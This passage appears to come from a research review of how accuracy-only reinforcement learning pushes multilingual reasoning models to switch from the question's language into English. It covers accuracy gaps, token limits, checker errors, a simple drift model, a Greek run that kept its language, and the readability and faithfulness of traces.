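That result points to a separate difficulty with understanding the question. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) tests models that each reason in one language, whatever the language of the question. Every non-English model did better on the English version of the benchmarks than on the version in its own language, even though it still reasoned in its own language. The improvement was about four times as large for Swahili as for the three European languages.

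The 7B OLMo2 model that Park and colleagues trained on Chinese problems shows a similar effect. After training, it solved 89.6% of the test problems when it read them in English and 83.3% when it read them in Chinese, although its responses to the Chinese versions contained almost no Chinese. The language of the trace therefore can't explain the 6.3-point gap, which probably comes from misreading the Chinese or from flaws in the translation.

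Park and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same test. Of the problems that the trained model solved in Chinese, it also solved 95.7% in English. They take this as support for the view that the model was sending Chinese questions through its English reasoning, but the figure alone is weak evidence. The model solved 89.6% of all the problems in English, so it would have solved about that share of any random selection of them. Before training, the overlap was already 93.7%, even though about 81% of the words in the model's responses to Chinese questions were still Chinese. Easy problems tend to be easy in any language, which alone produces a high overlap.

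The number of problems the model could solve only in English fell sharply, which is better evidence that it was applying an existing English skill to Chinese questions.

### Fewer words for the same number of tokens

A model that reasoned equally well in English and another language could still score higher in English if its responses were subject to a length limit. Developers set such limits in tokens, and the software that divides text into tokens usually uses fewer of them for English than for other languages. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that a Greek word took 2.32, 2.39 and 2.51 times as many tokens as an English one in the three model families they used.

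A token limit is therefore about 2.4 times tighter in Greek than in English. XReasoning allowed each response 16,392 tokens, which hold as many words in Greek as roughly 6,800 tokens do in English. A response that reaches the limit before giving a final answer earns no reward, however good its reasoning.

This matters only when traces are long enough to approach the limit. After Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek, its median trace fell from 1,788 tokens to 586 because the new traces used far fewer words. In their Greek version of OpenAI's Gpt-OSS, the median rose from 396 tokens to 640. Both Greek medians are far below a limit of many thousands of tokens. Hard competition problems need much longer traces, and a tighter limit could make a model get more of them wrong.

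Kwon and colleagues checked whether length explained their results and found little sign of it. In Qwen's tokens, the translated solutions were 31% longer than the English ones in Korean, 23% longer in German and only 6% longer in Chinese. If length were the cause, German should have suffered much more than Chinese, but German showed no clear loss and Chinese lost 9.2 points on the medium problems. When they looked only at problems where both models finished within the limit, the English lead rose from 9.6 to 13.3 points over Korean and from 9.2 to 9.5 over Chinese.

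So skill can produce a gap even when the length limit has no effect, at least on problems with fairly short solutions. None of these experiments varied the limit, which would be the direct way to measure how much it contributes on harder problems.

### Correct answers that the checker misses

The checker can add to the gap if it handles English conventions better than those of other languages. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands, so 114.200 means 114,200. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their scorer parsed such an answer as 114.2 and marked it wrong. The defect affected 5 of 1,100 items, or less than half a percentage point of accuracy, which is far too little to explain the losses on XReasoning. In training, though, it would still penalize responses that write numbers the Greek way.

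Failing to give the answer in the requested format was a much bigger problem in the same study. The models were told to end with an answer line in a set format, and the scorer searched the rest of the text only if that line was missing. On math problems in Greek, the Qwen model that reasoned in Greek scored 83.3%, while the original, which reasoned largely in English, scored 92.9%. But the Greek-reasoning model left out the answer line in 18% of its responses, compared with 3% for the original. Among responses that included the line, the Greek-reasoning model scored 95.8% and the original scored 96.0%.

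Those last two figures may make the Greek-reasoning model look better than it is, since it may have omitted the line more often on problems it found difficult. Still, the gap of nearly ten points almost disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from how the model delivered its answers. Reinforcement learning later cut the share of all Greek responses without the line from 24% to 2.5%, and the model kept reasoning in Greek.

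XReasoning probably contains failures of this kind too. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B DeepSeek model on 100 translated mathematics solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The Telugu version learned to think in Telugu on more than 99% of the GPQA questions, up from 5%, but its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.0%. GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. At 3%, most responses almost certainly contained no answer that the scorer could read. They may have hit the length limit, become stuck in a loop or failed to put a letter in the box. An accuracy-only reward, like the published scores, would not distinguish these failures from bad reasoning.

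### When French looked better than English

Some of the published results seem to contradict the whole idea of an English advantage. Before any reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model in *Think Natively* answered 10.90% of French questions entirely in French. Its accuracy on all French questions was 36.91%, and its joint score, the share of responses both correct and entirely in French, was 7.05%. Dividing the joint score by the consistency gives the accuracy of the responses that were entirely in French:

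$$
\frac{7.05}{10.90} \approx 65\%.
$$

The accuracy of all the other responses follows from what is left:

$$
\frac{36.91 - 7.05}{100 - 10.90} \approx 34\%.
$$

Zhang and colleagues do not report these two rates. They are calculated from published averages, which give equal weight to groups of problems that differ in size and difficulty. Accuracy-only training removed French completely, even though the rates, taken at face value, suggest that French responses were right almost twice as often as the rest and should have become more common.

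The most likely explanation is that the model used French more often on easier questions. Suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions the model is right 80% of the time in English and 70% in French, and on hard ones it is right 20% of the time in English and 10% in French. If it uses French for 20% of its responses to easy questions but only 2% of those to hard ones, then 65% of its French responses are right overall, compared with 47% of its English ones. French appears to be 18 points better, even though it is ten points worse on both kinds of question.

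Some evidence suggests that models behave this way. Qi and colleagues tested the same two distilled models, and under the plain instruction both used the requested language more often on grade-school problems than on AIME. The difference was large for the 7B model (79% against 49%) but small for the 1.5B model (54% against 49%), so difficulty may not explain the whole effect in the smaller model.

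A second distortion is that "the rest" includes more than responses written entirely in English. A response that begins in French and switches to English halfway fails the strict consistency test, and one that breaks off before reaching an answer probably does too. The 34% is therefore an average over sound English responses, mixed ones and failed ones, rather than the accuracy of English reasoning.

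If French responses were better, they should have stayed better as the model produced more of them. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to get the 1.5B model to produce more French, and the same arithmetic applies to each. In the table, the second method starts the trace with a typical French opening word or phrase, and the fourth starts it by restating the question in French. All figures are percentages.

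| Method | Responses entirely in French | Accuracy of those responses | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 65 | 34 |
| French opening phrase | 7 | 58 | 38 |
| Instruction to use French | 20 | 48 | 38 |
| Question restated in French | 27 | 49 | 32 |
| Cold start | 50 | 35 | 14 |

Accuracy in French was much lower when more of the responses were in French, though the pattern is not perfectly regular. We would expect this if the first 11% came mostly from questions that were easy for the model. The cold start is weaker evidence than the prompts because it changed the model itself and lowered its overall accuracy.

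The last row also shows that the accuracy of "the rest" can be misleading. After the cold start, the model was right on 46% of English questions but on only 14% of its responses to French questions that were not entirely in French. If sound English responses to French questions were also right 46% of the time, and everything else in the rest was wrong, they would need to make up only 31% of the rest to produce that 14%. Those English responses would then have been right more often than the French ones, at 46% against 35%, though the table seems to show the opposite.

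### Letting the researcher choose the language

The French figures can't establish why English responses earn more reward, because the model chose when to use French. Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison by training the 1.5B model with and without a penalty for leaving the prompt language. With the accuracy reward alone (Naive-RL), the model averaged 50.0% on the five training languages. With the penalty added, it stayed in the prompt language 99% of the time but averaged only 31.7%. The 18-point difference is evidence that leaving the prompt language made correct answers easier to reach, although the penalty may also have slowed learning in other ways.

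An apparent gap between languages can also disappear in a controlled comparison. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's model scored 17.5 points lower in Greek than in English, but they later found that the English test had an easier mix of questions. When they used the same questions, required the answer in the same language and varied only the language of the reasoning trace, the difference shrank to 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The model had trained on tens of thousands of Greek reasoning traces, so this result is weak evidence about models without such training.

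Forced-language tests and controlled rewards are the best evidence that an English accuracy gap exists and that its size depends on the model, the language and the difficulty of the questions. Overlap between solved problems can't establish the gap, nor can the accuracy of responses whose language the model chose. Even the controlled experiments usually measure the combined effect of skill, length limits and checker errors. That combined effect is the relevant measure for predicting the results of accuracy-only training, because a rollout that runs out of tokens gets the same zero reward as one with a wrong answer from bad reasoning.

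## How does a small advantage become a complete switch, and when does it not?

A model that is a few points more accurate in English than in Ukrainian can stop using Ukrainian altogether because each round of training samples rollouts from the model updated in the previous round. A small preference for English can therefore build on itself.

### Two groups of eight

Suppose a model answers a Ukrainian question eight times. Two rollouts reason in English, and both are correct. The other six reason in Ukrainian, and two of those are correct. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages sum to +2 for the English rollouts and −2 for the Ukrainian ones.

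The update makes the two correct Ukrainian solutions more likely, which may improve the model's reasoning in Ukrainian. But it also makes the four wrong ones less likely, along with the Ukrainian words in them, so Ukrainian becomes less likely overall. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so English gains as much advantage as Ukrainian loses. Because a model tends to continue in the language it started in, making an English opening slightly more likely can change the language of a whole trace.

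Suppose that on a harder question two of the eight rollouts are again in English, but only one of the eight is correct, and it is in English. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct rollout has an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the other seven has about −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight, so the English total is +2.27, more than before, even though only half of the English rollouts were correct instead of all of them.

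If one of the two English rollouts and three of the six Ukrainian ones had been correct, both totals would have been zero.

### A two-language model

The same arithmetic gives a simple model of the whole training run. It is a simplification worked out for this case, not a published result. Assume that the model reasons in English with probability $s$ and otherwise in the prompt language. English traces succeed at the rate $p_E$ and the others at the rate $p_N$, and neither rate changes during training. The natural quantity to follow is the log-odds of English, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which is zero when the two languages are equally common. An ordinary gradient step changes it by an amount proportional to

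$$
\frac{s(1-s)(p_E-p_N)}{\sigma},
$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the first example, $s$ is 1/4, $p_E$ is 1, $p_N$ is 1/3 and $\sigma$ is 1/2. The expression comes to 1/4 per rollout, or 2 for all eight, which is the English total.

Under this model, a switch will look sudden. When English is rare, few groups contain an English rollout to compare with the others, so $s(1-s)$ is small and the share of English grows slowly. As English spreads, these comparisons become more frequent and the push toward English grows. The change slows again when hardly any of the other language remains. If the gap and the standard deviation stay fixed, going from 1% English to 10% takes about three and a half times as many updates as going from 10% to 90%.

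Drift should also be faster on questions where the accuracy gap between the languages is wide, unless the questions are too hard. If English rollouts succeed 10% of the time and Ukrainian rollouts 2%, about 72% of groups with two English and six Ukrainian rollouts will contain no correct answer and so provide no signal.

There should be no drift if English never appears in the rollouts, or if the two languages succeed equally often. In the second case, luck can still move the share of English a little in either direction.

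### Published versions of the same idea

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives a more general result for any number of problem-solving strategies. Training multiplies the probability of each strategy by a factor that grows exponentially with its average success rate, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. With two languages, the odds of English after training time $\tau$ are

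$$
\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\,e^{\tau(p_E-p_N)},
$$

where $s_0$ is the starting share. This is also an S-shaped curve, but the slow early phase is much shorter. Going from 1% to 10% takes only about half as long as going from 10% to 90%. The difference arises because Liu assumes an idealised update, the natural gradient, which removes the factor $s(1-s)$. The paper reports that GRPO stays very close to this formula, but the comparison uses the best-matching point on the curve, so it doesn't establish how quickly a real run gets through the early phase.

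Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the assumption that success rates stay fixed. They trained models on number puzzles, long arithmetic and difficult mathematics problems, then sorted the solutions into patterns, such as checking each step or checking only at the end. Training shifted the models toward the patterns that succeeded most often, while the success rate of a given pattern sometimes hardly changed. Languages may behave differently, because a model that gets more practice in English may also get better at reasoning in English, which would widen the gap and speed up the switch.

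Chen and colleagues also derive the effect of adding a penalty for departing from the reference model. At the optimum, the odds of a pattern are its original odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the ratio of the success gap to the penalty weight $\beta$. With two languages, a 10-point gap and 5% English at the start, a weight of 0.04, as used in *DeepSeekMath*, would stop the drift at about 39% English. A weight of 0.001 would allow an essentially complete switch. These figures use the raw reward, but GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation, which at least doubles its weight. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the 39% becomes 89%, so even the stronger penalty would not keep this model mostly in the prompt language.

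### Does the switch have the predicted shape?

The Llama run in Ukrainian switched language between steps 100 and 250 after a long period with little change, as the two-language model predicts. An S-shaped curve is weak evidence for this mechanism, because many self-reinforcing processes produce one. In the curves in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, the share of words in the prompt language also rose briefly before it collapsed. The two-language model cannot reproduce this rise, because with only two languages and a constant English advantage, English should gain from the start.

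A third pattern, traces that mix the two languages, could explain the brief rise. Suppose 75% of traces are in Ukrainian and succeed 50% of the time, 5% are in English and succeed 70% of the time, and 20% are mixed and succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate is 45%, so Ukrainian is also above average and initially grows as the mixed traces decline. Once the mixed traces have mostly disappeared and English has spread, the average rises above 50% and Ukrainian starts to decline. Chen and colleagues prove that a second-best pattern can delay the best one in this way, and that the delay can become extremely long if the best pattern is rare at the start. Park and colleagues did not track mixed traces separately, so this explanation of their runs remains a guess.

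The starting share of English also matters in both versions of the formula. Llama started its Ukrainian run with 16% English words and switched, while Qwen started with 0.7% and did not. If those word shares were also the shares of English rollouts and the gap were the same, Qwen would need about 18 times as many updates as Llama to reach half English in the two-language model, or three times as many by Liu's formula. But the real shares of English rollouts may be quite different, because the word counts also include English words in Ukrainian traces, such as headings.

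Dobler and colleagues relied on the same principle when they trained models to reason in languages other than English. They rewarded a language only if at least 2.5% of the model's initial traces were already in it. Chinese was the only language that qualified for most of the post-trained Qwen3 models, though German and Russian also qualified for the largest one. The 2.5% cutoff was a design rule, and they did not test where the threshold lies. The principle may also help explain why two of their models kept reasoning in the prompt language in a few cases despite a bonus for English, since a bonus has no effect if no rollout earns it.

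### Adding harder questions

Park and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which had continued to use Korean after training on translated GSM8K problems. It still used Korean when they doubled the length of that run to 2,000 steps. Then they trained the model for 2,000 steps on a mixture of GSM8K and about 7,000 harder problems from SimpleRL-Zoo, also translated into Korean. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model to imitate Korean solutions to both sets of problems. All figures in the table are percentages.

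| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Korean words | MATH500 accuracy | Korean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on GSM8K, 1,000 steps | 42.3 | 94.3 | 25.7 | 88.0 |
| GRPO on GSM8K, 2,000 steps | 43.1 | 94.0 | 27.1 | 86.5 |
| GRPO with harder problems, 2,000 steps | 47.5 | 14.5 | 46.7 | 2.1 |
| Imitation with harder problems | 42.5 | 96.8 | 30.9 | 94.5 |

The harder problems had the predicted effect. Doubling the number of steps made almost no difference, so a longer run alone can't explain the switch. The model that switched also scored 4.4 points higher on GSM8K and 19.6 points higher on MATH500 than the GSM8K run of the same length, which suggests a wider gap on hard questions.

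The imitation run shows that a model can keep using Korean when trained on these problems. It is a limited control, because imitation directly rewards the model for reproducing Korean text, while GRPO does not prescribe how the model reaches the answer.

The model also switched languages on the easy problems, where it had shown little sign of leaving Korean. Liu's formula suggests that a strategy becomes more or less likely according to its average success over all the training questions. If the choice of language is a general habit, a large English advantage on hard questions can therefore change how the model answers easy ones. The same would happen if the model learned to start with an English word whatever the question.

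The SimpleRL-Zoo problems are harder, but they also come from different sources, and their style may have prompted more English. Before training, English made up 2.4% of Qwen's words on the Korean MATH500 problems and 1.2% on GSM8K. Harder questions may therefore have sped up the switch both by producing more English rollouts and by making English more useful. Measuring the English accuracy gap separately on the two training sets would have made it possible to compare these effects, but Park and colleagues did not do this.

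### Keeping English out of the rollouts

If drift requires English rollouts, sampling fewer of them should slow or stop it. Two common settings, temperature and top-p, control how varied the samples are. Temperature scales the differences between token probabilities, and values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. Top-p restricts each draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. A top-p of 0.8 excludes the least likely tokens, which together hold at most 20% of the probability.

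Park and colleagues repeated the Ukrainian run with Llama-3.2-3B and changed only these settings. The first row is the final results minus the published changes. All figures except the settings are percentages.

| Sampling during training | GSM8K accuracy | Ukrainian words | MATH500 accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8 | 82.9 | 35.6 | 78.3 |
| Both settings at 1.0 | 70.9 | 0.3 | 47.6 | 5.6 |
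| Top-p 0.8 | 64.2 | 81.9 | 35.8 | 83.2 |
| Top-p 0.6 | 63.5 | 80.6 | 36.1 | 82.5 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 37.4 | 81.0 |

Lowering either top-p or temperature to 0.8 kept the share of Ukrainian words close to its original level. On GSM8K, accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than in the run that switched to English, but the model still made more than half of the original gain. On MATH500, accuracy was 10 to 12 points lower, and nearly all of the gain disappeared. Llama could improve on grade-school problems while staying in Ukrainian, but its improvement on harder problems came almost entirely with the switch to English.

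Lower randomness might also reduce accuracy by leaving the model with fewer different solutions to learn from. Another run by Park and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They discarded every rollout in which at least half of the words were English and sampled replacements until the group was full. The trained model wrote 88.0% of its words in Ukrainian and scored 63.8% on GSM8K, about the same as the runs with restricted sampling. This suggests that most of the lost accuracy came from the absence of English rollouts.

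Lowering the temperature had a larger effect than the two-language model predicts. If Llama began 16% of its traces in English and the choice depended on a single token, a temperature of 0.8 would reduce that share to about 11%. Llama would then take at most 45% longer to reach half English, but it should still get there if the run continued. But there was no sign of a drift. The choice of language may depend on several tokens in a row, in which case a lower temperature makes a complete English trace much rarer than this calculation suggests. The switch might also have come later in a longer run.

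Another accuracy-only run continued to produce mostly Ukrainian without any restriction on sampling. When Park and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K in Ukrainian and Korean together, it still collapsed, with 0.0% Ukrainian words on the Ukrainian problems. When they added Chinese and English questions, it finished with 79.6% Ukrainian words and 63.5% accuracy. This difference has no obvious explanation in the two-language model. With four languages, Llama may have had fewer Ukrainian questions in training. Or training on English questions alongside the others may have strengthened its tendency to match the question's language. Park and colleagues did not run the comparisons that would distinguish these possibilities.

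### The Greek model that did not switch

The strongest counter-example is the Greek study by Kirouane and Petrocheilos. They knew of the Park and Zhang results, and wrote that an accuracy-only reward would probably erode Greek reasoning first. So they designed a test and wrote down the rewards, comparisons and decision rules before training started. No improvement would count as a success if the share of Greek traces fell below 97%.

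They started with their fine-tuned version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token (here about 4 billion of 36 billion parameters). They had already trained it by imitation to reason in the language of the question, and 97.98% of its traces on 5,156 Greek test questions were in Greek. Both the imitation and the reinforcement learning used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones, called adapters.

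The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a temperature of 0.7, eight rollouts for each of 2,000 prompts, and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. Of the prompts, 800 were in Greek and 800 were the same questions in English. The other 400 included an instruction to reason in a particular language, which sometimes differed from the language of the question.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained four copies of the model on the same prompts in the same order. The first received rewards for answering correctly, using the requested answer format and finishing within 1,536 tokens. The second also received a reward for reasoning in the right language, and the third also received one for obeying the explicit language instructions. The fourth received random rewards. Researchers have found that random rewards can improve some Qwen models, so this control shows which changes depend on the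 content of the reward.

In the table, "missing answer line" is the share of responses that did not give the answer in the requested format. The last column is the share of traces in English when the question was in Greek but the instructions asked for English reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Greek traces | Accuracy | Missing answer line | English when instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
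| Before reinforcement learning | 97.98 | 73.7 | 24.1 | 44.8 |
| Random reward | 98.06 | 74.0 | 22.1 | 44.1 |
| Accuracy, format and finishing | 98.22 | 77.2 | 2.5 | 48.8 |
| With a language reward | 98.02 | 77.2 | 5.6 | 45.9 |
| With a reward for obeying language instructions | 98.27 | 77.0 | 2.8 | 53.9 |

The copy with no language reward kept 98.22% of its traces in Greek and never switched language in the middle of a trace. Real rewards almost eliminated the missing answer lines, while the random rewards used as a control hardly reduced them. The run was therefore long enough, and the updates large enough, for the reward to change the model's behaviour, but it did not change the language. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos don't count this as an improvement, because changing only the random seed in their earlier training had moved accuracy by as much as 7.7 points.

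This reward had two terms besides accuracy, neither of which obviously favoured Greek. The token limit should have favoured English, since Greek text uses more tokens. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had first tried a limit of 1,024 tokens, which cut off about 90% of the responses.

The paper presents the result as an exception under the conditions it tested, not as a refutation of the earlier studies. Its experiments used one model family, with one seed for each reward.

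### Why did the Greek survive?

There may have been almost no English rollouts to reinforce. The 2% of traces that failed the test for Greek were not necessarily in English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that when an earlier version of the model, trained only to reason in Greek, answered the same 5,156 questions, 1.3% of its traces were mixed and none were English. The temperature of 0.7 made unlikely openings rarer, and Park and colleagues had seen Llama stay in Ukrainian even at 0.8. By contrast, the model got the answer format wrong often enough for GRPO to compare good and bad examples. With a failure rate of 24%, about 89% of groups of eight would contain at least one failure if the rollouts were independent.

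But fine-tuning a model to stay in the prompt language does not guarantee that it will. The model that Li and colleagues trained with PPO lost almost all of that habit in 700 steps. In the two-language model, a small share of English makes the drift start slowly, and only a share of zero prevents it. The Greek model may therefore have been drifting toward English too slowly to switch before training stopped.

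The Greek run was short. Its 2,000 prompts produced 16,000 rollouts, only 6,400 of them for ordinary Greek questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training produced 16,000 rollouts in about 31 steps, and Dobler and colleagues used 256,000 in each of their runs. A short run with very few English rollouts would explain both the stable language and the improvement in format.

Adapters are a less convincing explanation on their own, because they can change the language of a trace. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already raised the share of Greek traces from zero to 98% by fine-tuning adapters of the same size. But that fine-tuning used a learning rate 200 times higher than the reinforcement learning did. Each reinforcement learning update may have been too small to establish a rare behavior, even though the updates together were enough to correct a common error.

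The English accuracy gap may also have been too small. It was only 1.4 points in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's controlled comparison, which used an earlier version of the Greek model. The gap behind Llama's switch to English is unknown, but the runs that stayed in Ukrainian finished about 6 points lower on GSM8K. If we take 6 points as a rough estimate of that gap and generously assume that 2% of the Greek model's rollouts were in English, the two-language model predicts a push toward English about 30 times weaker than Llama's. The smaller gap makes the push about four times weaker, and the rarity of English makes it about seven times weaker again.

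One result hints at what happens when English rollouts are available. Before reinforcement learning, the model complied 44.8% of the time when told to reason in English about a Greek question, so those training prompts must have produced plenty of English. After training with no language reward, compliance rose to 48.8%, but it fell slightly in the random-reward control. Perhaps the accuracy reward favoured English once there was some to reinforce. But compliance also rose, from 83.7% to 84.7%, when the model was told to reason in Greek about an English question, so it may simply have become better at following instructions. The 4-point rise is also below the 5-point minimum that Kirouane and Petrocheilos set in advance for treating a change in compliance as real.

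The English questions in the training set may also have helped, as they may have in the four-language Llama run. They let the model earn rewards in English while still using the language of the question.

English seems most likely to have failed to spread in the Greek model because the run was short and had very few English rollouts, but the small accuracy gap between the languages is also a strong possible explanation, and both could be true. To test this, researchers could fine-tune several copies of the model so that 0%, 5% or 20% of their traces on Greek questions were in English, then repeat the same reinforcement learning with the reward for accuracy, format and finishing. Before training, they would measure the gap by having each copy answer the training questions in both languages. If English spread only in the copies that began with some, the original run lacked enough English rollouts.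 If it spread in none of them, the gap was probably too small or the adapters too restrictive, and repeating the experiment with all the parameters trained would help distinguish those two. Running the 0% copy ten times as long would test whether the original run had stopped too early. Each copy in the original experiment took about 78 GPU-hours, so the longer run would need only about 780.

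## Is reasoning in English a fault?

Whether the switch to English is a fault depends on what the user needed from the response. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the only correct answer was not in the question's language. A question in German asks how much profit a math club made from a bake sale. The base model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered in German and got $131. After GRPO training on German questions, it answered in English and got $78, which is correct. Another version, trained with an added reward for keeping to the question's language, answered in German and got $76.

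A club treasurer who wants only the figure should prefer the English response. A German pupil learning to solve such problems may not be able to follow it, but would learn a wrong result from either German response.

### Readers who need the working

Qi and colleagues, in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, argue that a reasoning trace in the user's language matters as much as a correct answer, because the user can then read and check it. They expect unreadable traces to undermine trust, especially on complex tasks. Zhang and colleagues build a similar judgement into their joint score, which counts a response only if it is both correct and in the prompt language.

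These arguments are plausible, but neither group tested them on readers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who make the same case for Greek, call their claim about auditing a hypothesis. Researchers could test this directly by giving people faulty traces in English and in their own language and counting the errors they find. People who read no English would almost certainly find more errors in their own language. But many people who ask questions in German or Greek also read some English, and it is unclear how much they would benefit.

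### Does the trace show how the model reached its answer?

An auditor also needs the trace to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on grade-school problems in eleven languages. They made models reason in the language of the question, changed a number in the last sentence of the trace, and asked for the answer. The change should mislead a model that relies on its trace. The 32B distilled DeepSeek model gave the altered number 12% of the time in English and 40% to 61% of the time in the other ten languages.

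Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely more on their traces outside English. But a model may ignore a planted error because it detects a contradiction with earlier steps, so the English result could reflect better checking. Another of their tests supports this reading. When they deleted the last third of the trace, the same model's accuracy fell by 26 points in English and by 14 to 35 points in nine of the other languages. By that measure, the model relied on its English traces about as much as on those in the other languages.

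The pattern also varies by model. The 7B and 8B distilled models gave the planted number more than half the time in English, well within the range for their other languages. Two Qwen3 models rarely gave it in any language. These results don't support a general rule that English traces are more or less faithful than traces in other languages.

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) examined the successive layers in which a language model processes text, converting the state of each layer into its most likely token. When the 70B distilled DeepSeek model worked on logic puzzles in Hindi, those tokens were mostly in Latin script, and Hindi's own script appeared only in the last layers. Latin script was more common on harder puzzles, both in the layers and in the written traces.

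This suggests that an English trace may be closer to the model's internal processing than a Hindi one. However, the method identifies only the script of one favoured token per layer, so it can't show whether a trace in either language leaves out important reasoning steps.

### An English trace with an answer in the user's language

Someone who puts accuracy first might accept English reasoning as long as the answer comes in the user's language. The case for this is strongest where a model reasons poorly in that language. Wang and colleagues gave models puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the models had to work out which islanders were liars. They blocked every token outside a chosen script while the model wrote its trace, then let it answer freely. Restricting the trace to Latin script raised accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115% in relative terms,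 depending on the model. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles also rose with traces in Latin or Chinese script.

Wang and colleagues use these gains to question whether developers should try to eliminate language mixing. Their results for French are harder to interpret. Accuracy on French puzzles was highest with Latin script, which English also uses, so the test can't distinguish reasoning in French from reasoning in English.

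The compromise works only if the answer stays in the user's language. In the released models that Wang and colleagues tested, final answers stayed closer to the question's language than the traces did. They attribute this to training that focuses on the final answer. But these models had also had other kinds of training, so the finding may not hold after accuracy-only training.

The examples from accuracy-only training are less encouraging. The English response to the German bake-sale question also ended with an English sentence, and Park and colleagues' vase response was in English throughout. We can't tell from Zhang and colleagues' consistency score of zero how often the answers switched along with the traces, because a response fails if either the trace or the answer leaves the prompt language.

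A developer could also translate the English trace for the user. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that reasoning remains useful after translation. When they translated a model's Swahili or Telugu traces into English and inserted them after questions in other languages, the model usually scored higher than with the original traces. But they tested whether the model could use the traces, and they translated into English rather than from it. A translated solution may be good enough for a pupil, but an auditor would also have to trust that the translation had neither hidden nor added an error.

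### Does leaving the question's language help?

Some researchers go further and argue that models reason better when they are free to leave the question's language. Huang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the same kind of mathematics problems in different languages. The table shows results, as percentages, on a translated version of MATH500. The last two columns give language consistency for questions in Chinese and German, averaged over six test runs.

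| Language of the training questions | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, German | Consistency, Chinese | Consistency, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.1 | 38.9 | 16.3 | 91.4 | 94.5 |
| English | 62.7 | 53.7 | 50.9 | 89.0 | 96.2 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| German | 62.8 | 61.4 | 60.7 | 4.8 | 0.0 |

The model trained on English questions still answered German questions in German, while the one trained on German questions stopped using German and scored about ten points higher on German questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that training on non-English questions produces reasoning that transfers better between languages, and suggest that German's complex grammar may contribute.

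A simpler explanation for most of the table is that training on German or Chinese questions gave the model an incentive to switch to English, and it then did almost as well in every language as it did in English. On English questions, which required no switch, the three trained models scored nearly the same. Switching can't explain everything, because the German-trained model also beat the English-trained one on grade-school problems in English, by 91.0% to 85.8%.

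Using an instruction and a language reward to keep the German-trained model in the question's language raised its German consistency to 99.9% but lowered its average accuracy over six languages from 61.4% to 52.0%. The paper also attributes a smaller drop, to 60.5%, to the instruction alone. But with only the instruction, the model's German consistency was still 0.0%, so that drop is little evidence of how reasoning in German affects accuracy.

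A model can also switch for just a word or two. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a Qwen-family model that is strong in both Chinese and English. The model switched languages at least once in 77% of its responses to the Chinese version of MATH500, although only about 4% of the tokens were in English. Many switches were for technical terms. In one response, the model used the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. A common Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless".

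When Li and colleagues blocked English tokens, the model's accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 points. But on 118 problems from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, the model did better when restricted to Chinese. They suggest that it reasons better in Chinese on such problems but still switches to English out of a habit that usually helps.

They also tested individual switches, by blocking one that the model was about to make or forcing one where it was undecided. In 80% of about 12,000 such tests on MATH500, the switch did not affect whether the answer was right. It turned a wrong answer into a right one in 10.5% of cases and did the reverse in 9.2%. Helpful and harmful switches were therefore nearly balanced, although the paper calls language mixing a deliberate strategy. A small classifier trained to predict which switches would help raised accuracy by an average of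 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao problems, so the model's own choices could be improved somewhat.

### Why the studies of language mixing disagree

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite in *Logic-RL*, that language mixing hinders reasoning, and recommended penalizing it. They trained a 7B Qwen model on the same kind of truth-teller puzzles, written in English. Responses that contained certain words from other languages generally scored lower than responses without them.

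This comparison doesn't control for puzzle difficulty. Wang and colleagues found that harder puzzles generally led to more language mixing across six languages and twelve models. Harder puzzles also lead to more wrong answers, so mixed responses would score lower on average even if the mixing did no harm. A model may also switch languages because it is already stuck. Li and colleagues describe QwQ switching from Chinese to English after running into trouble, and often still failing to solve the problem.

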